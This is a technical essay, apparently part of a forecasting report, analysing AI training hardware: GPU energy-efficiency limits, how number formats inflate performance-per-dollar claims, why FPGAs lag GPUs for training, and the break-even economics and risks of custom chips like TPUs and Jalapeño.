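| Input | Plausible range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3×10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
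| N, transistors switched or wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2×10^−11 to 2×10^−10 farads |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for Q starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, which is about 3×10^−21 joules at room temperature. Reliable switching takes at least ten times as much. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5×10^−17 joules per operation, which gives 9×10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues sampled the whole ranges and got a lower central estimate of 4.7×10^15, because the larger of the two energies dominates their sum.

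They then assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. This puts the ceiling at 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman describes efficiency historically doubling every two years. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. They would reach the value one standard deviation lower after about 11 years, which is still later than 2030.

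An experimental Nvidia chip shows that GPUs could still become more energy-efficient. Dally reports that it performs 9.56×10^13 4-bit operations per joule for inference, about four times the H100's efficiency after the same adjustment for bits. The chip achieved this with half of its inputs set to zero and at its lowest voltage, where its clock runs at about a twelfth of its top speed. Because the chips run so slowly at that voltage, a developer would have to buy many more of them to save energy this way.

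That would be a poor trade at current prices. Ho and colleagues compare an H100's price of $30,000 in 2023 with about $3,000 for the electricity to run it for five years. The cost of making smaller transistors matters more, and the gains from shrinking them are slowing. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing of transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If everything else shrank in proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area.

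### Larger packages and faster racks

The V100 and the H100, at about 815 square millimetres each, were already close to the largest chip that standard lithography machines can print in one piece. Blackwell GPUs get around this limit by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so each of its two pieces is only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100, and most of the gain came from using more silicon.

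Nvidia has also enlarged the group of GPUs that can communicate at NVLink speed. The standard H100 server connected eight, at 900 gigabytes a second each, and extra switches could extend the network to 256. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72, at 1.8 terabytes a second each. These changes help keep utilisation up as training runs grow, though they don't raise a chip's peak speed.

### What a dollar buys

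Published comparisons of GPU generations often mix number formats. According to Nvidia figures repeated in an investor presentation from the venture-capital firm BOND, the performance of a $1 billion data centre rose 225-fold between 2016 and 2024. Dividing each year's total performance by the number of GPUs shows which peak speed Nvidia used. The 2016 figure is 2.2×10^13 FLOP/s per GPU, the 16-bit speed of the P100. The 2024 figure is 2×10^16 FLOP/s, which a Blackwell GPU reaches only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The last column of the table restates every generation in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, in units of 10^18 FLOP/s.

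| Generation | GPUs for $1 billion | Performance as published | Factor to remove | Comparable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal, 2016 | 46,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volta, 2018 | 43,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ampere, 2020 | 28,000 | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Hopper, 2022 | 16,000 | 63 | 4 | 16 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 11,000 | 220 | 8 | 28 |

The 225-fold gain becomes 28-fold, or about 50% a year instead of nearly 100%. Tensor cores provided a large part of the smaller gain in a single step. From 2018 to 2024, after tensor cores had arrived, performance per dollar grew about 33% a year, close to the 35% that Epoch AI used to calculate the best length for a training run.

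Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates higher recent growth, at 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36–66%). It covers 24 types of AI chip, including ASICs, weights them by spending and adjusts for inflation. To compare number formats, it multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits, so an H100 counts the same in 8 bits as in 16. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which accounted for 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

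Multiplying speed by the number of bits only partly corrects for the effect of 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, so its adjusted speed is still 1.5 times as high in 4 bits as in 16 or 8. Epoch AI rates it at roughly 200 times the P100, which is much closer to the 4-bit result of about 180 than to the 16-bit result of 120. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, the GB300 therefore offers about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, rather than 2.33 times. That makes it a worse buy for raw speed than the GB200, which offers 1.76 times. Fitting the same quarterly data with this correction lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

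Even 40% may be too high for a long projection, because the data cover only three years and end just after a new generation took over. To stay on the 49% trend, Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, would have to offer 2.2 times the GB300's performance per dollar by mid-2027, two years after GB300 sales began. To stay on the 33% trend, it would have to offer 1.8 times as much. Because number formats have fewer bits left to remove, Nvidia would have to get more of that gain from silicon, packaging or lower prices.

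If performance per dollar grows 33–49% a year from 2025 to 2030, a dollar will buy four to seven times as much computing. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs 400 times as much computing as Grok 4's training run, so higher spending, longer runs and better utilisation would have to supply the remaining factor of 55 to 95.

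## Judging whether FPGAs have a place in training

A GPU's number formats are fixed at the factory, but the owner of an FPGA can add a new one to a chip already in use. In the 2010s this flexibility led some engineers to expect that FPGAs would compete with GPUs, even in training. Whether they can depends on how much slower and less energy-efficient the flexibility makes them.

### How an FPGA works

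The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of its inputs. A table with four one-bit inputs stores 16 bits. If only the entry for 1111 is a 1, the table acts as an AND gate. Other contents make it compute any other function of four inputs. A flip-flop beside the table holds the result until the next clock tick. Wires with programmable switches connect the tables into larger circuits, such as adders. A file called a bitstream sets the contents of the tables and the positions of the switches.

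A multiplier made of lookup tables takes up a lot of space, so modern FPGAs also contain fixed memories and arithmetic blocks. *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a common AMD block that computes (A + D) × B + C and can multiply a 27-bit number by an 18-bit one. Engineers can't change its width, but they can pack two narrow multiplications into it. In decimal, one multiplication can give both 3 × 7 and 5 × 7 if 3 and 5 are first combined into 5,003, because 5,003 × 7 = 35,021 contains both 21 and 35. Yang and colleagues use the binary version to multiply two 4-bit weights by the same 16-bit number at once.

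### What the flexibility costs

*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compares the same circuits built on an Altera FPGA and as ASICs, using comparable 90-nanometre manufacturing processes. The table shows how many times larger and slower the FPGA versions were on average, and how many times more power they used.

| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
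|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables only | 35× | 3.4× | 14× |
| Tables and fixed multipliers | 25× | 3.5× | 12× |
| Tables and fixed memories | 33× | 3.5× | 14× |
| All three | 18× | 3.0× | 7.1× |

Most of the extra area goes to the programmable wiring. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the lookup tables and flip-flops took up 3.4% of the area, which by itself implies a gap of about 29×. Fixed blocks narrow the gap because they are nearly the same as the circuits in an ASIC. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using every fixed block on the chip would need 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. The blocks hardly improve speed, partly because signals may need extra wiring to reach their fixed positions.

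Matrix multiplication can make heavy use of an FPGA's arithmetic blocks, so the 4.7× area gap is more relevant to AI than the 35× gap. But if the FPGA is also three times slower, an ASIC of the same area does about 14 times as much work in the same time. A GPU has much of the same advantage because its circuits are also fixed. The measurements are nearly 20 years old and cover small circuits, so they are only a rough guide to current chips.

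### What engineers expected in the 2010s

Microsoft's Project Catapult put FPGAs into its servers, at first to speed up the ranking of Bing search results. Ovtcharov, Ruwase and colleagues, in *Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Specialized Hardware*, then used an FPGA to run image-recognition networks three times as fast as earlier FPGA designs, and with more work per watt than a GPU. Microsoft's later Project Brainwave ran neural networks in real time for Bing and Azure, the company's cloud service, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Its FPGAs could handle each request without waiting to collect a batch.

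Intel, which had bought Altera, compared its FPGAs with Nvidia's Titan X Pascal GPU in 2017. *FPGA 2017 Part 1 FPGAs vs GPUs* (2017), a review, reports that the Stratix 10's results in matrix multiplication ranged from 10% better than the GPU's for pruned networks, which have many weights set to zero, to 5.4 times better for binarised ones, in which every number is +1 or −1. Binarised networks suited the FPGA because its lookup tables can handle one-bit numbers efficiently, while the GPU had no circuits for them. The Next Platform, a trade publication, suggested that FPGAs might come to handle both training and inference efficiently.

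FPGAs were used for inference at large scale, as Brainwave shows. The prediction that AI would move to shorter numbers also came true, but GPUs benefited most. Yang and colleagues recount that Brainwave's number format, in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, was a precursor of the MX formats that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs now run directly. One-bit networks, where Intel's lead was largest, did not become the standard for large models.

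Intel responded to the GPU's tensor cores by building similar blocks into the Stratix 10 NX, which *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2023) calls Intel's first AI-optimised FPGA. Intel's *Real Performance of FPGAs Tops GPUs in the Race to Accelerate AI* claims that the chip performs far better than Nvidia's T4 and V100. This is a vendor's comparison, it covers only real-time inference, and the V100 dates from 2017.

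### Why FPGAs did not take over training

*LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the specifications of AMD's V80 FPGA and Nvidia's A100, both made on 7-nanometre processes. The arithmetic speeds listed for the V80 assume the 250-megahertz clock that the paper's design achieved.

| | V80 | A100 | A100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer operations per second | 2.5×10^13 | 6.24×10^14 | 25× |
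| 16-bit FLOP/s | 5.3×10^12 | 3.12×10^14 | 59× |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 8.2×10^11 | 2.0×10^12 | 2.4× |
| Peak power | 190 W | 300 W | |

The V80 is no faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones because its arithmetic blocks don't directly support 16-bit floating point. The A100's lead is far larger in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth, so under the roofline model the gap between the chips differs greatly between inference and training. When a model generates text for one user, it uses each 16-bit weight once per token, or about one operation per byte fetched, so memory bandwidth limits both chips and the A100 is at most 2.4 times as fast. With the large batches used in training, both chips reach their arithmetic limit, and the A100 is 59 times as fast.

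The gap is wider with the H100, which has about 187 times the V80's 16-bit speed. 200,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 72 days. Matching them would take 37 million V80s, which would draw about 7 gigawatts, compared with 0.14 gigawatts for the H100s. A better design might run the V80 at a higher clock speed, but even tripling the clock speed would leave millions of extra chips to buy, connect and power.

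Training is also harder to fit on an FPGA than inference. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that FPGAs have limited on-chip memory for intermediate results and gradients, and that training methods change often.

Changing an FPGA design is slow. A GPU program usually recompiles in seconds or minutes, while placing a large FPGA design on the chip and routing its wires typically takes hours. The outcome is also hard to predict. Kuon and Rose repeated the process five times for each circuit because the circuit's speed depended on the random starting point. When Yang and colleagues added a 4-bit format to an existing design, they had to halve the width of another processing unit because the full-width version could not be routed.

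Engineers can avoid most of this by loading a ready-made processor onto the FPGA and writing programs for it, as Intel did for its comparison. But that processor runs on slower, less dense hardware than a GPU does, and Nvidia's tensor cores and low-precision formats removed much of the remaining reason to accept this disadvantage.

### Actual training experiments

Researchers have trained very small models on FPGAs. In *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025), Tian, Lu and colleagues designed a trainer for transformers with about 9 to 23 million parameters on AMD's Alveo U50. They replaced each weight matrix with a chain of much smaller ones, which shrank the largest model from 93.5 to 1.8 megabytes and let all its weights fit on the chip. *LocalTrain* (2026) trained small image-recognition networks on a KV260, a low-power AMD board,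 and compared it with Nvidia's Jetson, a GPU module for small devices.

| Experiment | GPU | Training time compared with GPU | Energy compared with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 9 million parameters | RTX 3090 | 4.1× | 28% less |
| Tian and colleagues, 23 million parameters | RTX 3090 | 4.5× | 21% less |
| *LocalTrain*, CIFAR-10 images | Jetson | 1.86× | 40% less |
| *LocalTrain*, SVHN images | Jetson | 1.82× | 42% less |

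In both comparisons, the FPGA and GPU use the same precision, which is 32-bit floating point for the transformers and integers for the image networks. The FPGA was slower every time but used less energy. Tian and colleagues report up to four times less energy, but only when the GPU also uses their compressed method, which is poorly suited to GPUs. The table compares the FPGA with ordinary training on the GPU.

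Even the smaller energy saving is weak evidence about large-scale training. Tian and colleagues trained on one 32-token sentence at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle, and took the FPGA's time and power figures from design-software reports. Their GPU, an RTX 3090, is a consumer card from 2020, and GPT-3 has about 7,500 times as many parameters as their largest model. *InstantFT* (2025) reports 16 times better energy efficiency when adapting a small network on an FPGA, but the comparison is with an ARM processor, not a GPU.

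### Language-model inference

FPGAs compete best when a model serves one user at a time, but their reported advantage depends heavily on the GPU's software. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites FlightLLM, an FPGA design that ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model 1.2 times as fast as an A100. A study by He and colleagues found that better software sped up the A100 by a factor of 2.38 on such a model. With those improvements, the A100 was 2 to 6.37 times as fast as leading FPGA designs, including FlightLLM, with similar or better energy efficiency.

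He et al. tried to regain the lead by replacing multiplications with table lookups. Their method rounds each pair of inputs to the nearest of 64 standard pairs and each pair of weights to one of 16, then looks up the result in a precomputed table. For example, inputs (6, 3) and weights (1, 3) should give 6×1 + 3×3 = 15, but if the nearest standard input pair is (6, 2), the table returns 12. Such rounding errors lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 33.1% to 30.8%.

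With this method, the V80 generated text 1.10 times as fast as an A100 using 4-bit weights and was at least three times as energy-efficient. For a 32-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues project that the V80 would be only 0.8 times as fast. The H100 has about 1.7 times the A100's memory bandwidth, which would probably erase the V80's speed advantage on the smaller model too. The method also relies on fixed weights, but training changes them at every step, so the tables would need constant rebuilding.

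*Cruella* makes a fairer comparison on precision. Yang and colleagues ran models with the same 4-bit weights on an AMD Alveo U55C and an Nvidia A40, one user at a time. With a context of 512 tokens, the A40 was on average 2.7 times as fast as the U55C but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. At 16,000 tokens, it was 4.2 times as fast and used 1.18 times as much energy per token. The A40 is two generations older than Blackwell, so these results don't show that FPGAs would use less energy than current data-centre GPUs.

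*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) compares an FPGA with a recent consumer GPU, the RTX 5090. The FPGA was 1.58 times as fast and used 89% less energy per generated token. However, the FPGA used integers while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the energy sensors were not calibrated against each other. None of these studies compares an FPGA at equal precision with a data-centre GPU from the H100's generation or later.

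### Where FPGAs are useful

FPGAs can also work alongside GPUs. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives an FPGA the parts of inference that mostly search and fetch stored data, and leaves the heavy arithmetic to a GPU. This cut energy use by a factor of 1.07 to 1.65 for most of the methods tested, and by 4.66 for one.

Cloud companies use FPGAs in network cards, where engineers can update the circuits as requirements change. Chip designers use them to test a planned chip and its software before paying for manufacture. For example, Tian and colleagues present their trainer as a step towards an ASIC. FPGAs can indirectly contribute to large training runs, but a forecast of training compute for 2030 can leave them out.

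### What would change the outlook

At the peak speeds above, an A100 performs 16 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as a V80, and 37 times as many 16-bit ones. To close that gap, FPGAs would need a training method that saves at least that much energy and that GPUs can't run efficiently. *BitLogic* (2026) explores one possibility, which is to use gradient descent to train networks designed to run directly in an FPGA's logic. It reports hardware results for recognising handwritten digits, which is very far from training a language model.

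Manufacturers could also make FPGAs better for training by devoting more of the chip to fixed arithmetic blocks and faster memory, but each step would make the chip more like a GPU and leave less room for programmable logic. FPGAs would benefit more if the best number formats began changing faster than GPU makers could add them, but so far GPU makers have kept up.

A convincing test would train the same model to the same loss on FPGAs and on current data-centre GPUs, with the best precision and batch size for each, and measure total time, energy and cost. Using a model with at least a billion parameters would show whether the method works on more than small problems. Even if FPGAs did better, their advantage might be temporary, because once a training method is stable and widely used, a company can build it into an ASIC and avoid the overhead of programmable wiring.

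## Judging when a custom chip beats a GPU

An ASIC has no programmable wiring, and its designers can also leave out the parts of a GPU that its job doesn't need. The saving depends on how much of a GPU's energy and silicon those parts use. The developer has to weigh that saving against the cost of designing the chip and the risk that its models will change before the chip arrives.

### Where the saving comes from

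An ASIC can save energy by using less control logic, moving less data and doing simpler arithmetic. Google's Norman Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the TPU cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold by leaving out complex control logic and using each number it fetches more than 100 times. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

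*Arch2030* (2016) estimates that a custom chip can use up to 10,000 times less energy per operation than software on a general-purpose chip. GPUs already achieve much of that saving. For example, removing all the instruction overhead from the first tensor cores would let them do at most 1.27 times as much work per joule.

Two chips from 2026 suggest a similar limit. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares OpenAI's first custom chip with Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Jalapeño's main piece of silicon performs 1.34×10^16 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts. Each of Rubin's main pieces is of similar size, is made with the same manufacturing process and performs 1.75×10^16 at 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño therefore performs between 0 and about 26% more operations per joule. These are peak specifications, and Jalapeño's are for a revised version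 that was still in the factory in August 2026.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. Each cell holds one weight. When an input arrives from the left, the cell multiplies it by the weight and adds the product to the running sum from the cell above. It then passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

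Suppose the inputs are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each cell in a two-by-two grid holds one weight. The first number of each input row enters the top row of cells, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later, as the sum from above arrives.

| Tick | Top left, weight 5 | Top right, weight 6 | Bottom left, weight 7 | Bottom right, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
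| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The bottom cells output the answer, the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The array fetches each input once but uses it twice, and no partial sum goes back to memory. The first TPU's array had 256 rows and 256 columns, so it used each input in 256 multiplications. It could perform 65,536 multiplications per tick while reading only 256 inputs.

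The cells in the example are idle half the time because the array has to fill and drain. With 100 rows of inputs instead of two, the work would take 102 ticks and the cells would be busy 98% of the time. Large training batches therefore suit systolic arrays.

When a weight matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks the size of the chip's array, some of the array's cells go unused. A 256×256 array has to load a 600×600 matrix in nine blocks, which fill 61% of its cells on average. A 512×512 array needs only four blocks, but they fill just 34%. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the larger array would take 32 microseconds for this matrix, compared with 18 for the smaller one. A developer can avoid most of this waste by choosing layer sizes that are multiples of the array's width.

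### The first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the GPU's performance per dollar. The chip used 8-bit integer arithmetic and ran only networks that had already been trained. Google still bought GPUs for training.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card, all in use in Google's data centres in 2015.

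| | CPU | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2.6×10^12 (8-bit) | 2.8×10^12 (floating point) | 9.2×10^13 (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 5.1×10^10 | 1.6×10^11 | 3.4×10^10 |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Speed on Google's mix of work | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU overall, but its advantage ranged from none to 60-fold across the six networks tested. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server. The TPU averaged less than a quarter of its peak speed because its memory was slow. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that using the GPU's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance.

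We can infer little about training today from these results. For one of the networks, Google required an answer within 7 milliseconds, which forced the GPU to use small batches and held it to 37% of its best throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. Training has no such time limit. The GPU also had no tensor cores, and Google ran it without its boost mode. Later GPUs added the circuits for matrix and low-precision arithmetic that had given the TPU its lead.

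### The training TPUs

Google released TPU v2, its first TPU for training, in 2017. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* reports that the project had a limited staff and budget even at Google. The seventh-generation TPU had 2.3 times the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, close to the GB200's 2.5 times.

In 2026 Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which Vahdat announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Up to 9,600 of the training chips can work together in one "superpod", according to ABI Research's *Google Splits Eighth-Generation TPU Portfolio Between Training and Inference*. In November Google announced two variants due in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*, the 8tx keeps data encrypted for customers such as government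 agencies, and the 8i Max puts two chips in one package to handle very long prompts. Of the four chips, Google promotes only the 8t mainly for training.

The split suits the two jobs because, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*, arithmetic limits training, while memory limits the generation of text one token at a time.

### The break-even calculation

A custom chip has a large fixed cost, which the developer has to recover from the saving on each chip:

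break-even volume = fixed design cost / saving per chip

The saving has to compare custom chips and GPUs doing the same amount of work. If a GPU costs G, a custom chip costs A, and r custom chips do the work of one GPU, replacing a GPU saves G − rA.

MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) lists prices of $10,500 to $15,000 for a TPU and $40,000 to $50,000 for an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. These prices are only a rough guide because they come from a second-hand report on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The peak speeds above give an r of about 1.1. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the saving is $45,000 − 1.1 × $12,750, or about $31,000 per GPU replaced.

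An outside buyer saves less. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times, says TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs for competitive throughput, a saving of $13,500 on a $45,000 GPU. The lower TPU price is probably what Google pays Broadcom, which helps turn Google's designs into finished chips, while an outside buyer also pays Google's profit.

Public figures for the fixed cost are poor. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom's 'Jalapeño' AI chip* says it can reach tens of millions of dollars, a figure that probably leaves out much of the engineering and software. The $500 million and $2 billion in the next table are illustrative.

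| Fixed cost | GPUs to replace at a saving of $13,500 each | GPUs to replace at a saving of $31,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 3,700 | 1,600 |
| $500 million | 37,000 | 16,000 |
| $2 billion | 148,000 | 65,000 |

A frontier developer can reach most of these volumes. A 90-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 160,000 H100s or 64,000 GB200s, which is enough to recover a $500 million design cost at either saving. A university that needs a thousand chips could not recover even the smallest design cost.

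Nvidia could also reduce the custom chip's cost advantage by cutting its prices. Shan and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to Broadcom's lower profit margin. A 20% price cut by Nvidia would shrink a saving of $13,500 per chip to $4,500, and recovering $500 million would take 111,000 chips instead of 37,000. Outlook Business notes that running several kinds of chip also adds to software and engineering costs.

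### The risk that models change

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024, and expect most of the production late in 2027, more than three years after work began. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, report that neural networks grew 1.5× a year and that the mix of work changed. At that growth rate, a network becomes about four times as large between the start of such a project and its main production.

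A simple model shows how much risk a buyer can accept. Suppose there is a probability q that the chips become useless soon after purchase, so the developer has to buy GPUs anyway. With custom chips at $31,500 and GPUs at $45,000, the expected saving per chip is

$45,000 × (1 − q) − $31,500

If q is 15%, the expected saving halves from $13,500 to $6,750, and the break-even volume doubles. If q is 30%, the expected saving is zero, and no volume can recover the design cost. The highest risk a buyer can accept therefore equals the discount. Google pays much less per TPU, so it could accept a risk of up to 69% under the same assumptions.

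An outdated chip is more likely to run new models slowly than to become useless. Late delivery is a more common danger. GPU performance per dollar grew about 33% a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a custom chip that costs 30% less for the same work loses its advantage if it arrives 15 months late.

### How much each design fixes

A more specialised chip can save more, but it depends more on models staying the same. The next table lists designs from most to least flexible.

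| Design | What the hardware fixes | What can still change | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | Large matrix units and a set of number formats | Any model that consists mostly of matrix multiplication | Training and inference |
| Cerebras's wafer | The same, with memory and processors on one wafer | As above | Training and inference |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | A balance of arithmetic, memory and links that suits language-model inference | The model and its weights | Inference |
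| Transformer-only chip | The transformer's sequence of operations | The weights and, within limits, the model's size | Mainly inference |
| Chip with a model's weights built in | One trained model | Almost nothing | Inference |

To train a model, a chip must be able to update the weights, store the intermediate results for the backward pass, represent very small gradients and exchange them quickly with other chips. Trainium and TPUs since the second generation meet all these conditions. Cerebras makes one processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting it into many chips as other companies do, so data can travel further without leaving the silicon. It trained the Cerebras-GPT family of models on its own hardware.

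Jalapeño has a systolic array similar to the TPU's, but it handles small matrices better. OpenAI built it for inference on any language model, including other companies'. Shan and colleagues report that it produced more text per megawatt than Blackwell in almost all the settings they examined, and more than Rubin did in early results. Its lead in peak arithmetic is small or absent, so most of this advantage must come from moving less data and staying closer to its peak speed, which matters less in training. OpenAI supplied all the figures, though the analysts watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. The tests used fairly short prompts and older open models.

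Jacobs, in *OpenAI debuts Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip*, warns that a chip tuned to current language models may adapt badly if model designs change sharply. The risk is greater for a transformer-only chip, which might not run other kinds of network at all. Such a chip could train transformers only if its designers included everything needed for the backward pass.

Building a model's weights into the chip's circuits saves the most energy per operation, because the chip never has to fetch a weight. The multipliers also become simpler. To multiply a number by 5, for example, a circuit can shift its binary digits two places to the left, which multiplies it by 4, and then add the original number. But gradient descent changes the weights at every step, so such a chip cannot train the model it contains, and replacing the model means making a new chip.

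An inference chip can still contribute to training if it can load new weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer could use inference chips to generate the model's attempts, and GPUs or TPUs to calculate gradients from them. As RL takes up a larger part of training, chips like Jalapeño could free more of the training hardware.

### Who uses custom chips

Custom chips are already a large part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped rose 65% from the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled.

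Even so, some forecasts for the year look too high. MEXC cites the bank UBS's forecast of 3.7 million TPUs in 2026, and Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives about 4.3 million. Epoch AI's figures imply about 485,000 in the second quarter. If the first quarter was no larger, reaching 3.7 million would take at least 1.9 million in the fourth quarter, more than twice the third quarter's total. The counts may not be strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's figure covers only Broadcom and other companies reportedly also do TPU work.

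Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, leaving at most 21% for all custom chips. That share of spending understates custom chips' share of computing power, because they cost less per operation and Epoch AI counts TPUs at the price Google pays its suppliers. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and Epoch AI attributes this to Google's TPUs. The estimates are least certain for Trainium.

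The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that custom chips will outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028. These chips will run models for users as well as train them, so the number sold doesn't show how much training will move away from GPUs.

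The best survey of training hardware covers open models. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the documentation and code of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 (41%) and no sign of any hardware for more than 40%, so Nvidia accounts for at least 68% of the models with any sign of hardware. The method may overcount Nvidia models because it treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence. It also gives a small model the same weight as a frontier one.

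The available information on the largest models is patchy. In the next table, the Gemini data comes from Peake, the Claude data from Outlook Business, and the rest from Ríos and colleagues.

| Model | Training hardware |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | TPU |
| Anthropic's Claude | TPU, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, with no breakdown by model |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | Trainium and Nvidia GPUs |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nvidia GPUs |
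| DeepSeek V4 | Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, according to press reports |

Gemini is the clearest evidence that a developer can train frontier models on custom chips. The other examples show that developers often combine custom chips with GPUs. Jump Trading, a financial firm, trains some models on thousands of TPUs but still mainly uses Nvidia. Its technology chief told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by The Straits Times, that TPUs work very well for some of its tasks.

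### The accelerator wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argue that specialisation has a limit, which they call the accelerator wall. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) summarises their reasoning. A specialised chip gains by arranging a limited number of transistors to suit one problem. Designers make the largest improvements first, then need more transistors to find better arrangements. If the number of usable transistors stops growing, the returns from specialisation will shrink.

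The first TPU was about 15 times as fast as a GPU of its day at inference, while the seventh-generation TPU has a slightly lower peak speed than a GB200. GPUs closed the gap by also specialising in matrix multiplication, and neither design has much overhead left to remove from the arithmetic. A developer that moved its whole budget from GPUs to chips costing 30% less for the same work would get 1.43 times as much computing. Training compute is growing 5× a year, so it increases by that factor in less than three months.

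*Intelligent Computing* (2022) takes the opposite position and calls specialisation the only viable option for hardware over the next decade. It cites Thompson and Spanuth's argument that the slowing of Moore's law makes specialised chips more affordable. When general-purpose chips improve quickly, they soon overtake a custom design. A custom chip that costs 30% less than a GPU of equal performance keeps its price advantage for 15 months if GPU performance per dollar grows 33% a year, but for nearly four years if it grows 10%. Slower growth therefore gives the developer more time to recover the fixed cost.

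The two arguments are compatible. If transistors improved more slowly, each custom chip would be worth keeping for longer but harder to improve on. The wall limits gains on a fixed problem, and AI developers keep changing theirs. Four-bit training, for example, gave chip designers a new way to save energy once researchers found ways to make it work. Jalapeño's inference results suggest that data movement may offer more room for improvement than arithmetic.

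### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips may also influence which methods researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. She argues that specialised hardware makes it more expensive to try unusual ideas.

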